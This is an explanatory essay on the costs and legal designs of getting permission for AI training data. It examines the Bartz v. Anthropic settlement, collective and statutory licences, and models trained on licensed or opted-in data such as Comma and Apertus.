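The economist Ronald Coase explained in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) why such costs matter to the law. Suppose a developer would gain $5 from using a woman's posts, and she would accept $3 for them. If the developer needs her permission, it buys the posts. If it doesn't need permission, she could offer it up to $3 to leave them out, which is too little to make it give up $5. When bargaining costs nothing, the developer uses the posts under either rule, and the law affects only who ends up with the money.

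If striking a deal costs $4, the outcome depends on the rule. Under opt-in, the developer would have to spend $7 to gain $5, with $3 going to compensate her and $4 to the cost of the deal, so it leaves the posts out and a worthwhile use is lost. Without a consent rule, it uses them. But if she minds the use by $8, the lack of a consent rule leads to the worse result. To prevent the use, she would have to spend $9 to cover the developer's $5 and the $4 cost of the deal, so she puts up with a use that harms her by $3 more than it helps the developer. Expensive bargaining can therefore block worthwhile uses under opt-in and allow harmful ones without it, and a lawmaker has to guess which mistake will be more common.

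Costs also rise when a use needs several people's agreement. Michael Heller described this problem in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), starting with Moscow in the early 1990s, where shops stood empty while traders sold from kiosks on the pavement outside. So many agencies and tenants had a say over each shop that nobody could open it. If a film needs 50 permissions and each person is 98% likely to agree, independently of the others, there is only a 36% chance that all 50 will agree. The last person to sign can also demand a large payment.

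This argument applies to films, songs with several writers and group chats, but not to a million separate forum posts, where a developer can leave out the posts of anyone who refuses and keep the rest. The problems with forum posts are the cost of asking and the bias that results when certain groups refuse more often.

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the main alternative to asking in a 1972 article. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing unless the owner agrees to the price. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the owner's agreement but must pay an amount set by a court or other official body. For example, a property rule lets a homeowner refuse any private buyer, while a liability rule lets a government building a railway force a sale at an assessed value.

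*Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared such rules in a simulated market where Chinese hospitals sell data to AI firms. Consent rules did not increase trade or maximize total welfare, which was highest when buyers were liable for harm such as the re-identification of patients, because buyers control how securely they keep the data after the sale. But the evidence is limited. Real sales are mostly secret, so Zhang and Zhu estimated buyers' and sellers' preferences by putting survey questions to language models. The sellers are hospitals, not patients, so the simulation is also a poor guide to what patients would lose if they could no longer refuse.

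### Fifty-two cents for ten minutes' reading

Reddit's licence to Google brings in about $60 million a year. Reddit reported 116 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, so an equal split would give each of them about 52 cents a year, or less if the number has grown since. Reading a typical privacy policy takes about ten minutes. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $3.33, more than six times a year's payment. If all 116 million users read one, their time would be worth $387 million at the same rate.

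The comparison is a little unfair to individual contracts, because a person could read the terms once and stay in the scheme for years, though it would take more than six years of payments to cover the reading. Many users also post little or nothing. If a tenth of users wrote everything of value, each of those 11.6 million people would get $5.17 a year. The first year's payment would cover the reading and leave $1.84 for everything else.

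To estimate everything else, let *k* be the cost of asking one person, *p* the share who agree, and *m* the cost of completing and running a contract with someone who does. The company spends *k* on people who refuse too, so a deal is worthwhile only if

*v* > *a* + *k*/*p* + *m*,

where *v* is again the value of the data to the buyer and *a* the asking price. The table uses invented but modest figures for a platform that already has an account for every user. It assumes that a request costs 10 cents and that 35% agree.

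| Step | Cost for each person who agrees |
|---|---|
| Sending requests, including to people who decline | $0.29 |
| Reading the terms for ten minutes | $3.33 |
| Checking identity and authorship | $1.50 |
| Recording use and handling withdrawals | $0.25 |
| Sending one payment | $0.30 |
| Total | $5.67 |

On these figures, individual contracting becomes worthwhile when a person's data are worth $5.67 plus the price they ask, or almost $9 for someone who asks $3. Reddit posts fall short of that threshold, and so do browsing histories, which added about 74 cents a year to what advertisers spent. A HarperCollins author's $2,500 is far above it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that individual creators usually fall below the minimum deal size that AI developers will consider.

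Software could lower the total. If a program read the terms for each user, as Laudon's information agents were meant to do, the cost would fall to $2.34, still more than four times a Reddit user's equal share. Standardisation might also help. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare data with grain, which was hard to trade until standard grades and warehouse receipts meant buyers no longer had to check every farmer's load. Grading works because one farmer's wheat can replace another's. If one person's data could replace another's in the same way, it would be cheap to trade, but each person's share would also be worth very little.

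### What it cost to find the owners of 482,460 books

Reaching strangers costs much more than reaching account holders, and *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best-measured case. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading books from pirate websites, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

That sum settled claims over pirated copies and is not a licence price. The first judge in the case had faulted the pirated downloads but not the training, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors and publishers gave up their claims over past copying but did not license any future use, and they kept the right to sue over what Anthropic's models produce. The payment of about $3,000 per work is four times the usual legal minimum for damages, $750, so it mostly reflects what each side might have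 won or lost at trial.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes how the administrator collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organisations, the US Copyright Office, commercial book databases and the web. The administrator wrote to 594,945 people and firms connected with the 482,460 listed works. It could not reach about 89,000 of them, or 15%, but its notices reached at least one person or firm for 99.5% of the works, partly because a book often has more than one owner.

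Reaching one owner of a book was enough for this settlement, but a rule that required everyone's consent would mean reaching every owner. If each owner independently has an 85% chance of being reachable, a company could reach both owners of only 72% of two-owner books.

By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. By the May hearing, the share had risen to 92.77%, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026). Some estimates put average participation in such settlements below 10%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

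A licensing scheme for ordinary people could not expect a rate close to 91%. Each work was worth about $3,000, and it counted as claimed if just one of its owners filed. Publishers also had a strong reason to file. Bloomsbury alone had 14,087 titles on the list and stood to receive about $21 million. The list contained only books that were easy to trace, since each needed a standard catalogue number and a timely US copyright registration. The lawsuit accused Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books. Some were duplicates, but many were missing from the list because nobody had registered them.

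| Where the $1.5 billion goes | Total | Per claimed work |
|---|---|---|
| Class lawyers' fees | $101.6 million | $231 |
| Reserve for administration and other future costs | $18.2 million | $41 |
| Past litigation expenses | $2.6 million | $6 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 | $0.10 |
| Authors and publishers | $1,377.5 million | $3,127 |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million, and the judge cut their fee to 6.8% of the fund. The administrator's bill is a better guide to what a licensing scheme would cost, because such a scheme would not need to win a lawsuit. The bill is about $15 million, or $25 for each person or firm notified. It is only 1% of the fund because the payments are so large. If a developer spent $25 on each stranger it approached and one in ten agreed, it would pay $250 per contract before buying any data.

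The $15 million does not include the time authors spent arguing with their publishers. Authors and publishers of trade and academic books split the money equally by default, but educational books have no default split. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) describes a letter in which the Textbook and Academic Authors Association said that many textbook publishers claimed 85% to 95% of the money. An author who disagrees has to negotiate with the publisher. Some authors had lost their contracts or didn't know whom to contact, and a lawyer would probably cost more than the claim was worth. The contracts often run to more than 20 pages and do not mention AI training.

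The author Shelley Powers wrote to the administrator that seven of her works still appeared as disputed even after she and her publisher had agreed on a split (Powers, 2026, *Anthropic Settlement*). A court-appointed special master decides the remaining disputes, and nobody can appeal the decisions.

The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, about ten and a half months after it was reached, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Three law firms then filed two appeals over fees, and a dissatisfied class member filed a late appeal. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect, provided no late appeal went ahead.

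The first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. They were set at about 70% of each award, with payments for works still in dispute held back. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that authors had begun receiving money that week, at $2,203.56 per work before any split with a publisher. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay its last instalment of $450 million. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) reported that the company's stock market flotation in November made the money due within 30 days.

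The settlement was affordable to run partly because silence counted as acceptance. Owners of only 1,802 works validly opted out. Owners of more than 30,000 others had neither opted out nor filed a claim by the May hearing, and they still lost the right to sue over the past copying. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel could not understand the notice, which was in English, and learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline. The judge let her and her co-author opt out but refused the other late requests.

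### When publishers ask their authors

Publishers already have contracts with their authors, so asking those authors about AI should cost little. In 2024, Cambridge University Press invited its authors to sign a contract addendum before it licensed their books for AI. The same year, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its content for an initial $10 million without letting individual authors refuse, and many of them learned of the deal from the news.

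In 2025, Johns Hopkins University Press chose an opt-out, giving authors a deadline to refuse and telling them to expect less than $100 per title from a licence. This choice fits the cost formula. At $2,500 a book, a publisher can afford to keep asking authors for signatures, but at $100, a few emails and a phone call could use up much of the money.

An opt-in campaign treats silence as refusal, although the author may have moved, died or missed the message. Suppose a press writes to 10,000 authors and 15% reply, two thirds of them in favour. It can license books by 1,000 authors under opt-in and by 9,500 under opt-out, 8,500 of whom never answered. More than 850 MIT Press authors replied to a survey the press ran in late 2024, and many objected to AI training or wanted conditions such as attribution. A publisher that treated silence as consent would therefore be wrong about some authors.

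### One licence for many works

A collective licence avoids most of the negotiating. Ten AI companies that each want permission from 50,000 songwriters need 500,000 contracts. If the songwriters join one society, the total falls to 50,010, one for each member and one for each company. In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, introduced such a licence for AI training. Its members choose whether to take part, and companies must use software meant to trace which songs influenced the music a model produces.

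Voluntary societies cover only their members, so a developer still lacks permission from everyone else. Under an extended collective licence, a society that represents most owners of a certain kind of work can license the work of all owners, including non-members, unless they object. Norway uses one for the National Library's online Bookshelf. The library pays Kopinor, the Norwegian licensing society, and people in Norway can read older books online, including books by authors who never joined Kopinor. An author or publisher can have a book removed.

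In November 2024 Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree that would have allowed extended licences for AI training. It withdrew the draft two months later, after creators complained that they would have to opt out to keep their rights. In the United States, such a licence would probably need an act of Congress, because courts seem unlikely to create one by themselves. In 2011 a judge rejected a settlement over Google's book scanning that would have given up absent authors' claims over future uses. The order approving the Anthropic settlement mentions that case and limits the settlement to claims over past conduct.

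A statutory licence goes further and removes the owner's right to refuse. American law lets anyone record a cover version of a song that its owner has already released, as long as they pay a set royalty. A similar licence lets streaming services use songs without asking, but somebody still has to find the songwriters to pay them. When a central body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, took over that job in 2021, the services handed it $424 million in past royalties they had been unable to match to owners.

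In a December 2025 working paper, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a statutory licence that would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work to which they have lawful access. Owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue to a single non-profit body, which would distribute it. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted training to be free unless an owner opted out.

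Tying payment to revenue means a start-up would not have to buy permissions before it had sold anything, and "lawful access" would let a newspaper keep its paywall. But a novelist who would not license her book for any sum would be treated the same as one who was glad of the money. If the committee set the rate too low, authors would be subsidising AI companies and could not raise the rate by refusing to license their work.

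The body in charge would also have to divide the money. If the rate were 1% and a developer earned $1 billion, ten million works sharing the $10 million equally would get $1 each, whether they were haiku or encyclopedias. Paying by length would reward padding. Paying by influence on the model would be fairer in principle, but Tamine found that the results can depend on which program scores the model's answers. The Anthropic settlement avoided 482,460 separate valuations by paying the same for every book. That was acceptable for legal damages, but an author whose books sell in the millions might not accept it for a permanent licence.

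Collective schemes reduce the cost of negotiating with people but not the cost of sending them money. If each payment cost $2.50 to send, a tenth of the administrator's cost per notice in the Anthropic case, a scheme would spend $290 million to distribute Reddit's $60 million among 116 million users. When shares are that small, the practical choice is to pay the money into a common fund. Kopinor already passes money to authors' and publishers' organisations, some of which award it as grants. Grants may support writing well enough, but they don't necessarily go to the people whose works were copied.

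### Whether the same schemes could cover personal data

Copyright holders are easier to find than the people in a personal dataset. Books have catalogue numbers, and writers' societies have addresses for many writers. There is no similar register of the people who appear in a collection of emails, and compiling one would create a new privacy risk. Paying them would require still more personal data. A claimant commenting on Writer Beware's article said that the settlement's website asked for a Social Security or taxpayer number.

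A royalty also compensates for lost sales better than for lost privacy. Most authors published their books to be read, and they stand to lose mainly income from training. People whose medical records or private messages go into a model may lose something that money doesn't replace, and their losses vary enormously. In the Facebook study by Collis and colleagues, about a quarter of people wanted at least $10,000 for their archive, while many others asked for less than $250. A statutory payment of $250 would be more than the second group asked for and far too little for the first, and officials couldn't tell from the files who belonged to which group.

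European law is a further obstacle. Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person concerned, who can withdraw it at any time. A society therefore could not consent for people who had never joined. A developer would need another legal ground to use their data, such as legitimate interest, which does not require payment. The developer would then have little reason to deal with the society.

Schemes of this kind look more promising for public posts, where people lose less privacy and a common fund could pay for something they value, such as moderation. For sensitive data, making buyers liable for harm, as Zhang and Zhu propose, may be a better liability rule than a fixed royalty because it would compensate the people who were hurt. Those people would still have to discover the harm and trace it to a buyer, which is difficult when data have changed hands several times.

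The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, is the closest existing law to a statutory licence for personal data. From 2029, hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make many kinds of records available for approved purposes, including research and training algorithms. Researchers and companies will work with the records in a secure computer system and pay fees towards the cost. Patients will be able to opt out but won't be paid, whereas authors under India's proposal would be paid but couldn't refuse.

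## AI models trained only on data used with permission

A developer can avoid asking millions of people for permission by using material under an open licence, which already gives everyone permission. A programmer who publishes code under the MIT licence, or a lecturer who puts a textbook online under a Creative Commons licence, lets anyone copy and adapt the work on stated conditions. A developer can also buy a bulk licence from a data holder, or ask each person to agree to AI training. Developers have built working models from openly licensed data and from bulk-licensed data, while asking individuals has so far supplied mainly speech recordings and conversations.

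### The Common Pile and Comma

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, forum answers and transcribed YouTube videos. Some of the text is in the public domain, meaning no copyright applies, as with books published in the United States before 1929. The rest has an open licence. The dataset excludes works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation.

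Kandpal and colleagues spent much of their effort checking licences. A Creative Commons label on a web page may cover only one photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. People also repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant, which is known as licence laundering. To avoid this, the team picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material and rejected some well-known collections whose labels it did not trust.

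Removing duplicates, poor scans and low-quality code left 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. The team used this text to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, so both went through much of the text several times.

The table compares these models with others of about the same size trained on unlicensed text. MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects, and the programming score is the share of problems a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

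| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 19.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 27.6 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

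Comma matches small models from 2023 and early 2024, but it is far behind Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, and even further behind the leading models of late 2026. Licensing doesn't explain the whole gap with Qwen3, because Qwen3 was trained on at least 18 times as much text and its developers had better methods.

In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the data, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The model trained on the Comma text averaged 40.8, compared with 43.7 for the one trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages. The Comma model did slightly better on MMLU but much worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (39.9 against 48.2). They link HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile. Much of this material is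 written by ordinary people who never thought about licensing it.

Free collections also limit what people can charge for their own data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that public datasets compete with paid ones and hold prices down. A developer that can train on millions of openly licensed papers has less reason to buy one more essay.

### Apertus and website opt-outs

Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), uses far more text because its test of permission is looser. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Most of the text comes from the open web, but the team removed sites whose owners had opted out through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated programs may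 copy.

The team applied these opt-outs retroactively. If a newspaper began blocking AI companies in 2024, the team also removed pages that a crawl had copied in 2015. This reduced the English text by about 8% and the text in other languages by 4%.

The Apertus team checked the robots.txt files of only the million largest English sites and the million largest non-English sites, and treated a site's pages as usable when no file was available. Apertus therefore relies mostly on the absence of an objection. The objection has to come from whoever runs the website, so someone who posted on a forum ten years ago can't use robots.txt to object.

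After further training to follow instructions, the larger Apertus model scored 69.6 on MMLU, compared with 87.5 for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 86.6 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, two models of similar size from 2024. It did better in other languages, and before the instruction training it scored highest of all the models compared on XCOPA, a multilingual test of reasoning. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that their learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, was too low, so opt-outs may not be the main reason for the model's weaknesses.

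The developers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). It can process images and sound as well as text, and is better at reasoning and using software tools. By September people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but it still struggled to compete because of weaknesses on key tasks, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

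### How much performance opt-outs cost

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of opt-outs. They trained two identical models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, one with all the pages and one without pages from sites that had opted out. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with all the pages and 42.8 without the opted-out ones, which is not a meaningful difference. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6.

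This fits the theory of marginal value, since other pages often contain the same facts. A publisher that blocks every crawler may also still have its articles in the training data because somebody else copied them. Removing opted-out sites lowered the share of documents with a long passage matching a New York Times page only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

The model trained without opted-out pages did worse in some narrower areas, including facts from tables and lists and rejecting false claims written to mislead it. Excluding these pages also weakened medical knowledge. When Fan and colleagues took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and added opted-out medical pages to its last stage of training, its score on biomedical research questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0. The same addition brought no gain in a much shorter training run, so opt-outs may do more harm as models improve.

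The experiment has two other limits. Both of the first two models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the one without the opted-out pages used more text from other pages instead. A developer that has already used nearly everything available can't replace what it removes. The models were also weak. Both scored 32.0 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25, and a stronger model might have benefited more from the missing pages.

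Stricter licensing had a clearer downside when the Apertus team chose examples for instruction training. In a test on the smaller model, removing examples without suitable licences lowered its MMLU score from 53.8 to 39.1, and from 51.3 to 25.3 under a stricter way of scoring. The average of the 11 other scores hardly changed. A few well-made sets of examples may therefore matter more than a large number of web pages, and a developer could commission replacements for the sets that lack suitable licences.

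### Licensed image and music models

Adobe launched its image generator Firefly in 2023. It trained the model on Adobe Stock, its library of pictures for sale, along with openly licensed and public-domain images. Adobe relied on terms that its contributors had already accepted, and did not let them opt out. It later paid them a bonus based on how many images they had supplied and how often customers had licensed those images.

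Adobe makes permission a selling point of Firefly by offering to protect business customers against some copyright claims over the pictures it generates. But in 2025 Adobe began offering image models from Google and OpenAI inside the Firefly app, which suggests its own model did not meet every customer's needs.

Stability AI trained its music generator Stable Audio 2.0, released in 2024, on audio licensed in bulk from AudioSparx, a stock music library with more than 800,000 audio files. The library's musicians could opt out. A single company, AudioSparx, had the files, the contracts and a way to pay the musicians.

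Buyers can't easily check a developer's claim that it had permission. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive, founded the non-profit Fairly Trained in 2024 to certify such claims. A developer qualifies if it owns its training data, has a licence for them, or uses data that are openly licensed or in the public domain. It can't rely on fair use. The certificate doesn't mean that every artist agreed, because a record label can license recordings without asking the musicians when their contracts allow it.

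KL3M, which its developer designed for legal work, was the first language model to receive the certificate. Its dataset excludes even material under Creative Commons licences that require adaptations to carry the same licence, so it consists almost entirely of government documents. When Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models on different collections, the model trained on the KL3M dataset had the lowest average score, 36.2.

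### What it would cost to write the data again

A developer could in theory avoid old permissions altogether by paying people to write everything it needs. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The formula is

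cost = number of words ÷ words per hour × hourly wage.

A trillion words would take 556 million hours and cost $2.14 billion. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost per word | Cost of a trillion words |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words a minute at $3.85 an hour | 0.2 cents | $2.1 billion |
| 30 words a minute at $20 an hour | 1.1 cents | $11 billion |
| 500 words an hour at $20 an hour | 4 cents | $40 billion |
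| What the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* spent on its 15th edition | 80 cents | $800 billion |

Kandpal and Raffel estimate that, even on the lowest assumptions, paying people to write the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, for every model they studied. For three of the ten companies they examined, it would have cost more than a year's revenue. They conclude that paying the people who produce the data should be the largest expense in building a model.

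Their figures measure the cost of replacing the text, which can be very different from what a buyer would pay for it. At about 0.2 cents a word, a 70,000-word novel would be valued at $150, but HarperCollins arranged a price of $5,000 per book. Someone who writes 10,000 words a year on Reddit would be owed $21, about 40 times what they would get if Google's payments for the site's posts were split equally among users. Rewriting 8% of a trillion-word collection would cost $171 million, yet Fan and colleagues found that removing that share of their training data made no difference to their models' general knowledge.

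The estimate is more useful for explaining why developers commission only particular kinds of data. They can afford to pay experts to answer the questions their models get wrong, but not to have the whole web written again. To pay the web's original writers, developers would also need to know who they are. Web pages have a standard place to record an author's name, but few pages use it, and a name alone isn't enough to send someone money.

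### Why people give data without a price

Mozilla started Common Voice in 2017 to collect speech for training voice recognition. Volunteers record themselves reading short sentences, and other volunteers check whether each recording matches the text. Mozilla released the recordings under CC0, a declaration that gives up copyright as far as the law allows. By 2025 the project had more than 30,000 hours of speech in over 130 languages.

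The volunteers receive no money, but some get speech recognition in their own language, which they want more. Companies have little commercial reason to build good speech recognition for a language with few speakers, so recording sentences may be the quickest way to get it. Catalan and Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, have some of the largest collections, far out of proportion to their numbers of speakers. Paying a few cents would do little to motivate these volunteers further, and it would give other people a reason to submit fake recordings.

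Donating is also easy. A sentence takes a few seconds to read aloud, and because the project supplies the text, speakers reveal their voices but not their private thoughts. In the condition for a sale, the asking price is zero and there is no payment to process, although volunteers still give their time.

People who donate recordings to Common Voice cannot control how they are used. Someone who helped improve dictation in Catalan may not have wanted to help train a program that generates artificial voices. Deleting a recording from Common Voice does not delete the copies that others have already downloaded.

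Apertus has begun using donated data too. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), its team arranged in September 2026 to receive feedback that users choose to share from Lumo, an AI assistant made by the Swiss company Proton. The Apertus instruction data also include about 299,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot.

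As Kandpal and Raffel note, projects like Common Voice and WildChat ask people to create something new in a narrow area, knowing that it will become training data. Getting permission for everything people have already put online would be much harder. Common Voice is also small compared with the 470,000 hours of openly licensed YouTube video that went into the Common Pile, whose team could use the video without contacting any of the speakers.

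| Project | Permission it mainly used | What contributors could decide about AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | Open licences, or no copyright | Nothing specific to AI |
| Apertus | No opt-out by the website | Nothing, unless they ran the website |
| Firefly | A data holder's existing terms | Nothing; they could not opt out |
| Stable Audio 2.0 | A bulk licence | Whether to opt out |
| Common Voice | Each speaker's agreement | Whether to record anything |

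### What these permissions leave out

About half of the text in the Common Pile dates from before 2020, when few authors could have expected chatbots to learn from it. Creative Commons licences cover media and formats "whether now known or hereafter devised", which supports the legal case for using this older text. But Kandpal and colleagues accept that someone who chose an open licence may never have considered AI training. Some authors had little choice of licence, because research funders often require open publication, and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange set the licence for everyone who posts. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require express consent to the specific use, so an old open licence from an individual would probably not be enough.

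Comma was trained on Stack Exchange posts because their licence allows reuse, and they make up 13% of its main training mix. But the Apertus team excluded them from its instruction data under rules against share-alike licences and providers that had opted out. Many open licences require crediting the author. Kandpal and colleagues can do this when they distribute the text, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the authors who influenced it.

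Licence labels can also be wrong, as many were in the audit that Jia and colleagues cite, or cover less than they seem to. FineWeb, one of the main sources for Apertus, has an open licence that covers only the collection, not the copyright in the individual pages.

A correct copyright licence doesn't mean that the people described in a text have agreed to its use. A court decision may be in the public domain and still describe a couple's divorce in detail. Kandpal and colleagues removed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices online) from most of their sources. The Apertus team removed email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers from its web text. Neither filter removes names, and removing them would be hard without ruining encyclopedias and news reports.

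Finally, a developer can bring in unlicensed material indirectly by training on another model's output. The Apertus team used answers from Llama and Qwen models, whose developers have not published their training data, to teach its own model which replies people prefer. The people who wrote WildChat's questions agreed to share them, but OpenAI's models wrote the answers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, which was trained on pictures taken from the web without permission. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text written by language models for this reason. But they used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the YouTube videos, and OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio collected from the web.
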